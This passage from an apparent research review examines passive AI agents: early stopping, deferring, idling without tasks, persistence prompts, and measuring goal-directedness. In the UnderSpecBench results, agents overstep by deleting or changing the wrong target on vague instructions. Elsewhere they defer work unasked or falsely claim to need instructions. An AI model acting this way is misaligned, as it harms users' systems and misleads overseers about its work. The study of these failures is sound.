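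These findings are compatible with Cognition's, because an agent tends to stop too soon if it underestimates the budget it has left, and to continue with a hopeless task if it underestimates the budget it needs. The models also differ, and Lin and colleagues asked for predictions about recorded runs rather than letting the agents decide when to stop. They calculate that ending each run when the model first predicted "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

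Giving an agent accurate information about its budget may not change its behaviour. Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells spending-control software, gave a GPT-5.4 coding agent 50,000 tokens per task and a running count of the tokens left. Ramp Labs warned the agent in the prompt that it would fail the task if it ran out. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. Ramp Labs says that success rates, spending and turn counts hardly changed, but gives no figures.

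Ramp Labs then added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns. An agent's failure to ask for more is therefore poor evidence that it had enough. When the harness forced a decision at the limit, the agent chose to continue 97% of the time if that was the default and 79% of the time if the prompt presented both options neutrally. This effect of wording is a good reason not to treat the agent's choice as a considered judgement about its progress. Ramp Labs concludes that companies need spending controls outside the agent, which its parent company sells.

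Liu and colleagues had more success with a budget counter, which raised accuracy by one to three points across three models and three sets of search questions. They also gave the models advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels and a reminder to make the best use of the remaining budget, whereas Ramp Labs gave only the numbers and a warning. The advice may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

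Carlon and colleagues' results support this explanation. They told Qwen3-14B to be concise and announced a token limit, which shortened its reasoning by 12% to 17%. The size of the limit hardly mattered, since raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on the science questions only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. On a broader set of exam questions, they told the model to reason concisely and give a usable answer early, without giving a number. This cut the median from 1,083 tokens to 679. When they stopped the model at 512 tokens, the instruction also raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

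This was one fairly small model answering single questions without tools, so agents may respond differently. Still, if an evaluator announces a larger budget and the agent's behaviour doesn't change, that doesn't show the agent had no use for the extra budget. A direct instruction to keep working might have more effect than announcing a larger budget.

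## Behavioural defaults

A behavioural default explains an agent's inactivity if the agent has the ability and the permission to do the task, and if an instruction that adds no ability changes whether it does the task. An example is "Keep going until the problem is solved", which contains no help with the problem, unlike "The bug is in the date parser", which gives part of the solution.

The second condition is better at confirming a default than at ruling one out. If the instruction changes nothing, the agent may lack the ability, or its default may be too strong for a prompt to change. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that no prompt can get to attempt hate speech.

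### Prompts that change how much an agent does

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends putting three reminders in every agent prompt. One tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request. Another tells it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and an optional third tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards. OpenAI reports that the reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by "close to 20%" in internal tests, and that they turned the model from a chatbot-like state into a much more eager agent.

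OpenAI doesn't specify whether the reminders raised the score by 20 percentage points or by a fifth of the original score. If the 55% it reports for GPT-4.1 is the score with the reminders, the model started from about 35% in the first case and 46% in the second. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from the persistence reminder. OpenAI found that explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, and planning may add some ability, because GPT-4.1 doesn't otherwise reason before it answers.

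The full prompt behind OpenAI's best score includes an instruction that if the model announces a tool call, it must make the call instead of ending its turn. This suggests that the model had been announcing calls without making them. In a harness like Codex's, only announcing the next step would end the run, so a small habit of phrasing can look like an agent giving up.

Later models still need this kind of advice. OpenAI suggests emphasising persistence and completeness in prompts for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.5, it tells developers to be explicit about when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* includes a sample prompt instructing the agent to pick the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it, rather than ask a person to confirm it.

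Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes one prompt for making Claude act by default and another for making it wait for clear instructions. With the first, Claude should implement changes by default and, if the request is unclear, infer the most useful action and proceed. With the second, it should not change any files without a clear instruction, and should offer information and recommendations when the request is ambiguous. The wording of a request can also affect whether Claude acts. It sometimes only makes suggestions when asked "can you suggest some changes", but edits the code when told "change this function".

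These two prompts are a convenient test for a default because neither gives the agent a new skill or tool. If an agent does far more under the first than under the second, its ability can't explain the difference. Anthropic publishes no measurements of this difference.

The right prompt also depends on the model. Anthropic says to watch for early stopping in long agent prompts with Claude Haiku 5.5, and lists caution that builds up as an issue for Claude Fable 5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it warns instead that forceful prompts written to make older models use their tools may now make the agent use them too much. An evaluator who gives two models the same persistence prompt is therefore also comparing how well the prompt suits each model.

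### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Some agents reason about a task at length instead of doing it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and described three such patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task based on its own prediction, without checking the result. In "rogue actions", it issues several actions at once that depend on one another, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. A language model read each run and scored it from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that the agent ignored its environment completely. The scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs.

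Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. But the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the scores, because OpenAI's o1 scored slightly lower with its reasoning effort set to high (2.43) than to low (2.77).

The score also predicted success within a single model. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice per bug at low effort and kept whichever run had the lower score, it fixed 27.3% of the bugs instead of 21.0%. But overthinking may not have caused the failures, because a stuck agent may fall back on planning when it has run out of things to try. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that this happens with the smallest models, which had the highest scores. If so, the inactivity would be a symptom of a capability ceiling.

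Cuadron and colleagues also switched o1 from the original text format to native function calling, the model's built-in format for requesting tools. o1 then fixed 47.7% of the bugs instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of its apparent reluctance to act was probably trouble with the text format. The same change helped o1 much less on another benchmark, so the format may not explain the whole improvement.

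These results are little help in estimating how often agents quit early. Cuadron and colleagues don't count premature disengagement separately, and their score rises both when an agent does too little and when it does too much at once. The models they tested are also old. Early quitting has other causes, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to underestimate its remaining context.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap between knowing and doing more directly. Their agent faces a row of buttons that pay different average rewards, with some randomness, and has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard solution is to give every button a score and always press the one with the highest. In a common version, a button with $n$ presses and an average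 reward of $\bar{r}$, after $t$ presses in total, scores

$$U = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent has rarely pressed. The bonus is infinite for an untried button, so the agent tries every button once before it settles on one.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to calculate these scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. With ten buttons available, the model tried an average of 6.5 and mostly stopped exploring after about ten presses.

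The model pressed a button on every turn, so this wasn't inactivity. It doesn't clearly meet the second condition for a default either, since the model was explicitly told to act on its calculation and mostly didn't. Other changes worked better. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button at the start, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the standard solution, so it could choose sensibly once it had the information. Training with a bonus reward for untried buttons raised exploration from 50% to 70%.

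Gemma2 is a fairly small model from 2024, and the gap between knowing the right step and taking it may be narrower in stronger models. Still, the experiment is a good reason for caution when an agent writes the right next step in its log and then does something else. The agent evidently knows what to do, but instructing it to act on that knowledge may not be enough.

### Refusing, asking and waiting

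An agent that takes no action may have refused or asked a question. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often each happens. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, gives coding agents vague instructions for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. If a run changed nothing relevant, a language model read the agent's last message and labelled the run as a question, a refusal or a deferral. A deferral means the agent only analysed the problem, made a plan or reported a dry run. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

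The table gives the results as percentages of all runs. The last two columns cover runs in which the agent acted. In those runs, it either did exactly what the user intended or overstepped by changing the wrong thing or more than it needed to.

| Harness and model | Asked | Refused | Deferred | Acted correctly | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 21.4 | 27.0 |
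| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 19.8 | 27.9 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 32.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 36.8 | 46.3 |

Refusals were rare in every configuration, as expected for harmless requests. Passivity in the strict sense is closest to deferring, where the agent neither objects nor is waiting for something it has asked the user for. A persistence prompt is a sensible remedy for deferring. It is the wrong remedy for an agent that has asked a good question and needs an answer, and it may be dangerous for one that has refused for a good reason.

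Answering the agent's question also helps test why it asked. An agent that only lacked information should start work once it has the answer. If it replies with another question whose answer it doesn't need, it is asking by default.

The harness affects whether an evaluator sees an agent ask a question or defer. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, where more of its runs ended in a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, though they didn't test this. If they're right, agents sometimes defer because they have no obvious way to ask a question. Those runs would resemble the ones in Kozachek and Srivastava's offices where agents wrote that they needed an instruction.

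### When asking helps

Waiting for an answer is worthwhile if the agent can't find the missing information itself. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by deleting details from tasks that agents could already make good progress on. They ran each task with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, who would reveal only the deleted details. The table covers three of the models they tested on two sets of 100 altered tasks, one from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many external tools, and one from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

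| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: solved without and with a user | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: solved without and with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Neither a low nor a high rate of asking the user for missing details is necessarily a fault. On MCP-Atlas, asking helped every model a lot. On SWE-Bench Pro, it helped mainly GPT-5.2, which asked about most tasks and got the best score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and gained nothing, but it had solved the most tasks when it had no user to ask. Perhaps it could work out more of the missing details from the code.

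How much an agent gains from having a user to ask also depends on the kind of detail that is missing. When Pu and colleagues deleted the name of a file or data source from MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40.8% of them alone and 83.7% with a user to ask. When they deleted background context, it solved 91.7% with or without the user, although there were few tasks of this type.

Pu and colleagues also changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions by adding a short note about the user to the prompt. Across 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, the model asked 186 questions without a note, 266 when the note described the user as waiting in the session to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The notes contained nothing about the tasks, so this is a clear case of an instruction changing a default.

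Being able to ask raised the average share of each task that the model completed by 16.7 points with the busy executive, 23.3 without a note and 25.6 with the waiting user, so the last 80 questions added only 2.3 points. An agent that stops to ask about everything will look inactive for much of the day and gain little from asking.

### The cost of acting beyond the request

The opposite default also has risks. For UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly it identified the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents did not have to seek approval. In the runs where they acted, they overstepped between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time, depending on the configuration.

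Most of the problems came from unclear targets. When the instruction named the exact thing to change, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several things were old, only 8.6% were correct, yet the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, compared with 70.9% when the target was named exactly. The potential for damage hardly affected how often they acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it could spread to a shared or live system.

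In the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 48%. DeepSeek-v4 both did the right thing and overstepped more often than any other model in the study. When they acted, the two models were about equally reliable, with 44% of DeepSeek-v4's actions correct and 42% of Haiku's. DeepSeek-v4's more active default increased good and bad results by about the same proportion.

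A prompt that makes an agent more active may do the same. In its sample prompt for GPT-5, OpenAI justifies proceeding on an assumption on the grounds that the agent can always adjust later. That is reasonable for draft code, which a person can review, but not for a deleted database. None of these studies tested the prompt on UnderSpecBench, so we don't know its effect there.

UnderSpecBench probably overstates the risk in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues describe it as a stress test, and it credits only one correct action per task. Four of the five configurations use small models, and companies often require approval for destructive commands. It still shows that an evaluator trying to fix an inactive agent should count overstepping as well as completed tasks, because a more insistent prompt could increase both.

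### Where passivity could come from

A passive default could have several origins. A model may have learned mostly from conversations in which it stops after each reply. Its training may have rewarded it for asking first, or penalised it for doing things nobody requested. Or its training may never have included starting work on its own.

The evidence for the first explanation is indirect. OpenAI's remark about GPT-4.1's chatbot-like state fits it, but the remark describes how the model behaves, not why. The reminders still helped even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 on a wide range of agent tasks, so if the habit came from chat data, that training hadn't removed it completely.

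Rewards for asking and penalties for unrequested action could explain why models differ so much in how often they ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses while DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency depends mainly on the model. Training is therefore a likely cause, but it's not known which part of training is responsible. They propose rewarding models for asking when a target is unclear and acting when it's clear, but they haven't tried it.

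The bonus for untried buttons comes closest to testing the last explanation. It shows that a model can learn to try new actions more often if training rewards them, but not that a lack of such rewards made the model passive in the first place. Pressing an unfamiliar button is also much simpler than finding something useful to do.

Psychologists have faced a similar question about animals. *From helplessness to controllability* describes experiments from the 1960s in which dogs that had received a series of shocks later failed to escape new ones, though they only had to jump over a small hurdle. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier called this learned helplessness and explained that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that the theory "got it backwards". Passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant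 events, and according to *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on their revision, learning can undo it.

Passivity can look learned when it actually remains because the agent never learned to act. This can be true of language models even though the biology of dogs doesn't carry over to them. If training taught the model to hold back, the developer can change the reward that taught it. A model that never learned to start work needs practice, and removing a penalty won't help it much. Finding a prompt that gets the agent working doesn't show which is the cause, since the prompt might work in either case. Comparing copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training would be more informative, because passivity that training taught should appear or grow at a particular stage.

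## Experiments that leave the agent to choose its task

Most of the agents described so far had a task, even if the instructions were vague. Researchers can test a behavioural default more directly by giving an agent tools and time but no task. Three studies did this, with very different results. In one, most agents read files until they ran out of turns. In the other two, agents designed an algorithm, wrote philosophy about their own nature or spent hours stacking blocks.

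### Offices with work waiting

Each of Kozachek and Srivastava's simulated offices covers one routine job: running a city's participatory budget, planning hospital ward cover, assembling a course catalogue or monitoring waterways. The researchers know how each problem in the records, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, should be resolved, so they can check what an agent writes. Only the agent changes the folder's contents. It can list, read and write files, create folders, run Python code and end the run.

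Ten models each ran under four prompts. Three let the agent choose its task: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth told the agent to write a short file summarising the files in the directory. With 15 runs per combination, this gave 1,800 open-ended runs and 600 with a task.

The explicit task raised the share of runs that produced something from 18.7% to 86.0%, but lowered the share that read the records from 96.9% to 50.0%. So in at least 36% of the runs with a task, the agent produced something without reading the records.

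Kozachek and Srivastava later added a fifth prompt, closer to how an office worker might instruct an agent: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." It made little difference. Among the nine models they could run again, 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% under the open prompts.

They also compared the offices with 1,000 earlier runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. Under open prompts, agents produced something in 16.0% of runs in the folder and 18.7% in the offices, a difference that could be chance. If agents had been idle in the folder because they had nothing to work on, the offices should have made them much more productive. The table gives the rates for each model.

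| Model | Empty folder, open prompts | Offices, open prompts | Offices, "see what needs doing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7 | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 | 33.9 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (4.5 in the last column) | 10.7 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
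| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Few of these models are close to the average of 18.7%. The top three account for 84% of the productive runs in the offices under open prompts, while six models produced something in less than 5% of their runs.

The production rate is also a poor guide to useful work. Apertus wrote nothing but filler, such as "hello world", in about half of its open-ended runs. Llama wrote a file in only 10% of its runs, although 33.9% counted as productive. In a typical one, it spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders, created four empty folders and wrote the same filler file three times. The rate understates Claude Sonnet 4's useful work. Half of its runs ended with a file whose content could be checked against the records, but each turn gets only one label, and a turn that writes a file can be labelled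 as something else.

Based on the files left at the end, 80.3% of all open-ended runs were "idle", meaning that they reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. Another 2.7% stopped after reading without writing anything. Of all runs, 9.3% left something that agreed with the records, 1.4% left something that contradicted them, and 6.3% left only filler.

Most of the models in the study are small or old by current standards, and the newest Claude model was much more active than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 for the fifth prompt, worked on at least one of the office's problems in 87% of its runs. Qwen came next with 20%, and six models never worked on any. Sonnet 4.5 also left a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs, so a more active default again produced more mistakes as well as more work. It was the only model run through Claude Code, Anthropic's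 coding harness, so the harness may explain part of its lead.

### Whether the agents could have done the work

In the explicit task, most of these agents showed they could write a file when told to, but not that they could do the work the offices needed. Summarising a folder is easy, especially if nobody checks whether the agent read it, whereas resolving a budget problem requires comparing several records and drawing the right conclusion.

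Choosing a task may itself be an ability, since the agent has to notice what needs attention, judge what is worth doing and turn that into a first step. Noticing doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The nine models that ran under both kinds of prompt named at least one of the office's problems in 72% of their open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3% of them. Still, an agent can name a pending review by repeating the wording of a record, without knowing how to resolve it.

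Two more prompts would help to separate these possibilities. One would name a specific problem and ask the agent to resolve it. If agents succeeded, they had the skill for that work, and only choosing or starting it could have held them back. The other would tell the agent to pick any useful job and finish it. If agents did so, they were able to choose a task but hadn't been doing so by default. None of the five prompts does either of these things. The summary task tells the agent both to act and what to make, so either instruction could explain its large effect.

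The wording of the fifth prompt causes another difficulty, because an agent that looked through the files and noticed an overdue review had done what the prompt literally asked. The agent could leave its answer in a file, but it had no way to tell anyone.

### The turn limit and the missing user

An idle run is one that reached a limit, so 80.3% of the open-ended runs are censored. Some of these agents might have started writing on turn 51. That seems unlikely for most of them, because the average open-ended run spent 17.7 turns re-reading files, but this isn't proof.

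The runs in the empty folder could partly show whether a 50-turn cap hides much production. They originally had a cap of 100 turns, but Kozachek and Srivastava counted only the first 50 to make the comparison with the offices fair. They released the full runs, so a reader could count how many first produced something between turns 51 and 100. The result would apply mainly to the empty folder, where the agents had much less to read before starting.

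Reaching the limit doesn't show that an agent was still trying, either. *Gemma the Unstopping*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, gave a Gemma model a tool for ending its own run. The model never used the tool when it didn't know how many steps were left, and used it in only about 2% of runs when it did know. Many of the office agents seem to behave the same way. Under the fifth prompt, six of the ten models ended their own run less than 2% of the time. Such a model may reach 50 turns only because it doesn't call the function that ends the run.

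Having no one to ask is a more plausible restriction. Agents said they needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended office runs, compared with 1.2% of those in the empty folder. GPT-4.1-mini said this in 62% of its office runs.

Even so, if we take the agents' statements at face value, the absence of a user can't explain most of the inactivity. In 51.7% of all open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and said neither that it needed an instruction nor that the files should stay as they were. These runs make up more than three fifths of those in which the agent wrote no file.

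There are also good reasons to doubt the statements. In 97% of its runs under the fifth prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it needed an instruction, but it usually went to work anyway. Qwen said the same in 60% of its runs in the education office under one open prompt. When Kozachek and Srivastava reworded that prompt without changing its meaning, the share fell to 0% with one version and rose to 100% with another.

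### Gemma's two zeros

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, is the hardest case to explain. It produced nothing under open prompts in either setting, possibly for a different reason in each.

The harness couldn't parse 54.7% of Gemma's turns in the empty folder. The agent has to write each action in JSON, a strict text format in which one misplaced quotation mark can make a command unreadable, so Gemma may have been trying to act.

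If the errors were spread evenly, Gemma still had about 23 readable turns out of 50, more than enough to write a file. But the errors may have been concentrated in commands to write files, the actions that count as production. Such a command has to contain the file's whole text, with every line break and quotation mark in the right form, while a command to list a folder is very short. Checking what Gemma was trying to do in the unreadable turns would settle this.

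In the offices, Gemma made only about one invalid action per 50 runs. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that its zero there is "a behavioral result". They are right that formatting can't explain it, but it isn't necessarily a behavioural default, because Gemma might have been unable to choose a task or carry one out.

Gemma's rate on the explicit task is the first thing to check. If Gemma wrote the summary in most runs, it could at least produce a file when told to. The ten-model average of 86.0% doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if Gemma had never written a summary and the other nine models had written one in 95.6% of their runs.

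Under the open prompts, 57% of Gemma's runs included a statement that it needed an instruction. Under "see what needs doing", only 3.3% did, but Gemma still wrote nothing. It read the records in fewer than half of those runs and identified a problem in only 10% of them. The lack of an instruction therefore seems not to have been the real obstacle. Poor formatting may explain Gemma's zero in the empty folder, while either a behavioural default or a lack of ability probably explains its zero in the offices.

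### Agents that start projects

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) found much more initiative. Szeider ran six models three times each. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", said it had no external task, and told it to choose for itself what to explore. The agent could store notes in a database and message a human operator, who replied but usually didn't write first. After each response, the harness passed the response back to the agent as a private note and started a new cycle. Every run lasted ten cycles.

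OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies. Some algorithms imitate the way ants mark good routes with scent trails, and o3 proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad ones. It wrote pseudocode, analysed a small mathematical version and drafted a Python script to test the idea. It had no way to run the script, so it traced the code by hand, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

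Only one other run, by Grok 4, became a project of this kind. In four runs, agents designed experiments on themselves, such as predicting their own next action. In the other seven, including all of Claude Opus 4.1's, they wrote about philosophical questions such as their own identity. None of the 18 runs was inactive.

However, the set-up made inactivity hard to observe. The agent couldn't end the run and had to respond in each cycle. The prompt also told it about its database, and every model stored several notes per run on average. These responses and notes might all count as production under a measure as generous as the one for the offices.

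Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. In the offices it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. In Szeider's harness it had no records to summarise and no way to stop, and it spent all three runs investigating itself. It also averaged 8.3 messages per run to the operator, more than any other model, while o3 averaged 0.7. So the same model behaved quite differently depending on what the harness provided. GPT-5 and o3 weren't among the ten models in the offices, so we can't tell whether they would have started projects there.

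### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put each of 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without giving it a goal. The agents, all called Eko, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and perceived the island as text. It had hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring, and the agents could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

The agents built towers, drew figures with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Eight climbed the Spire, the highest point on the island, and had to engineer a way up because no single jump reaches it. Six discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

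The instructions encouraged this sort of behaviour without naming any activity. One file described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. To test how much this mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a system prompt that contained little more than the workspace's location and how to reach the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs could miss a moderate effect, and a similar range doesn't imply a similar amount of activity, but the agents evidently didn't need the description to become active.

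The description wasn't enough to make other models equally active. Five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code received the full prompt and did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. As a group, they spent more time resting and editing their notes than acting on the island. The researchers gave explicit goals only to Claude agents, so it isn't clear whether the other models couldn't do more or just didn't.

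Opus 4.7 often declared itself finished and ended its turn, and each time the harness used for the Claude agents replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A harness like Codex's would have ended the run. The message gives no help with any task, so an agent that returns to building after receiving it had stopped because of a behavioural default rather than a lack of ability.

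The message telling agents to continue didn't always work. One agent finished a spiral galaxy made of cubes, wrote that it was resting, and then answered each further message with a single full stop. Cloos and colleagues also found that agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops, even though Claude Code summarises long conversations. They therefore reset the conversation and the island every hour, but let the agents keep their notes. Without these resets, the same model might have looked much more passive.

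Notes can also stop an agent from acting. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and added that climbing was a dead end. In 30 hours it never got onto any of the raised platforms, although the other 12 agents all learned to jump onto them. It still didn't climb when the researchers later gave it goals that involved the Spire. The model was clearly capable of climbing, and nothing on the island prevented it.

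Cloos and colleagues didn't test whether deleting that note would have led the agent to climb, but they did try deleting a false belief from another agent's notes. That agent believed it could stack blocks reliably only by throwing them. After the researchers erased every mention of this, it built significantly taller towers. An evaluator who finds an agent avoiding some kind of action should therefore read its notes before blaming the model.

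### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every way that could affect how much an agent does.

| | Offices | TU Wien | Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could work on | Records with unresolved problems | Its own ideas and notes | Hills, cubes, a rock and a ring |
| Length of a run | Up to 50 turns | 10 cycles | 30 hours |
| Notes carried forward | None, one session only | From cycle to cycle | Through hourly resets |
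| Someone to ask | Nobody | An operator | Nobody |
| When the agent tried to stop | The run ended | The next cycle began | The harness asked it to continue |

Memory can't explain why the island agents became active, because they started with empty notes. One tried to climb the Spire in its first hour and succeeded in its second. Memory probably made the later hours more varied, though. In 25 consecutive sessions, one agent reviewed a list of the figures it had drawn and then drew a shape that wasn't on it. Memory also made agents more capable. When Cloos and colleagues asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the Spire within an hour, those with 30 hours of notes placed an average of 10.3, compared with 3.5 for those without notes.

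Automatic prompts to continue explain much of what happened on the island but little of what happened in the offices. The office harness also kept calling the model until the model ended the run or reached a limit. Only 2.7% of open-ended runs stopped after reading without writing anything. The other unproductive agents had more turns and spent many of them reading.

The difference in time is very large, since an average office run took about 140 seconds. But the more active agents started quickly. In Szeider's study, o3 had set itself an objective by the end of its second cycle.

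Acting also has different consequences in different experiments. Moving a cube on an empty island affects nobody, but editing an office's records might cause trouble, so an agent could reasonably hesitate to do it without instructions. Agents rarely gave this reason, however, saying that the files should be left alone in only 0.8% of the open-ended office runs. The time limits and scoring differ too. An island agent had 30 hours to build a tower, while an office agent that spent its 50 turns understanding the records got no credit unless it wrote something down.

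The choice of model is the best-supported explanation. In the offices, production under the same open prompts ranged from 0% to 90%. Szeider's models also shared a harness, and some behaved the same way in every run. On the island, Cloos and colleagues compared three Claude models over ten hours, using another Claude model to score how playful their activities were. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

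We still can't tell whether the active models have more ability or a stronger tendency to use it. Opus 4.7 is larger and newer than Haiku 4.5, so both could have changed. Ability can't fully explain the difference, because Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, produced something far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, even if much of it was filler. Two fairly simple experiments could help separate ability from tendency. One would run Opus 4.7 in the offices under the same open prompts, and the other would give GPT-5.5 explicit goals on the island. If GPT-5.5 then built towers easily, its inactive hours there would look like a behavioural default.

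## Measuring how much of its capability an agent uses

Even an agent with an explicit goal may do less than it could. It might check one source when it had time for five, or submit its first idea. The result alone doesn't show whether this happened, because a strong agent that makes little effort can get the same score as a weak agent that does all it can.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it by measuring goal-directedness, which it defines as the degree to which an agent uses its capabilities towards its given goal. An interim report by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, instead counts competence as part of goal-directedness, because an incompetent agent with a bad goal is less dangerous. That definition is reasonable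 for judging risk, but it can't distinguish an agent that lacks an ability from one that doesn't use it.

### Predicting what the agent could have done

Everitt and colleagues' agents work in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It isn't told their heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each reading has a random error, typically 10% of the block's height. With five blocks, each is on average only about 0.8 cm taller than the next shortest, which is also the typical error in one reading of an 8 cm block. Averaging four readings halves that error, so repeated measurements help the agent pick the two tallest blocks.

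The researchers first test how well an agent can measure when that is its only task. The agent estimates the height of a single block, and they record its error over many runs.

They then simulate an agent that measures as accurately as the real one and makes full use of its estimates. In each run, a program estimates the height of every block by adding a randomly chosen error from those recorded to the block's true height. It picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights and records their true combined height. The researchers average the results of 10,000 runs to predict the tower height, then compare this prediction with the heights of the towers the real agent built in the full task.

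In slightly simpler notation than Everitt and colleagues use, their formula for goal-directedness is

$$G = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{actual}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{predicted}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the result, in this case the height of the tower, and the bar means the average over many runs. $\bar{R}_{\text{actual}}$ is what the agent achieved in the full task. $\bar{R}_{\text{predicted}}$ is the best average result that any agent with the same ability at the relevant subtasks could get, which the simulation estimates. $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is what an agent would get by acting at random, here by stacking any two blocks.

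An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its ability allows and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated the agent's ability.

Here is an example with two invented agents. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two out of five averages about 17.5 cm.

| Agent | Random result | Predicted result | Actual result | Goal-directedness |
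|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1.0 |
| Strong | 15.0 cm | 17.4 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5 |

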